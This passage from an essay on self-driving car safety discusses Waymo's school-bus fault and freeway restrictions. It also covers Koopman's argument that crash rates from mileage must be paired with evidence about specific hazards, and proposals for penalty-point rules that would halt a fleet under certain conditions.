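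The commenter's question is a fair challenge to this view. If cities had banned Waymo's cars because of the school-bus fault, more people would probably have been injured in ordinary crashes. But a city rarely has to choose between a ban and no restrictions. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving only from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., because its buses were running then. Waymo could have kept providing most of the service's benefit while it worked on the fault.

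Koopman also argues that a safety argument needs mileage, because recalls depend on someone identifying a specific defect. He imagines a fleet that drives about as well as an average 18-year-old, with poor judgement and too much confidence in its reactions, but with no particular fault that anyone could identify and fix. It could pass every investigation and still make the roads more dangerous as it replaced older, safer drivers. Only a crash rate would reveal this. However, the crash rate missed the school-bus fault, which was a specific defect. Mileage is therefore necessary evidence about the overall level of harm, but the company also needs other evidence for each serious hazard and each new version.

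Waymo also acted differently in the two cases while it was still unsure. It restricted freeway driving after the first six freeway entries and again after the next seven. In Austin, it refused the district's request and kept driving during school hours. A safety case could settle such decisions in advance by stating how many failures of a given kind, over how many encounters, would require the company to stop driving on certain roads or at certain hours. Koopman suggests that states could impose a similar rule by giving the software penalty points like those on a human driver's licence. After enough points, the whole fleet would have to stop driving in those conditions.
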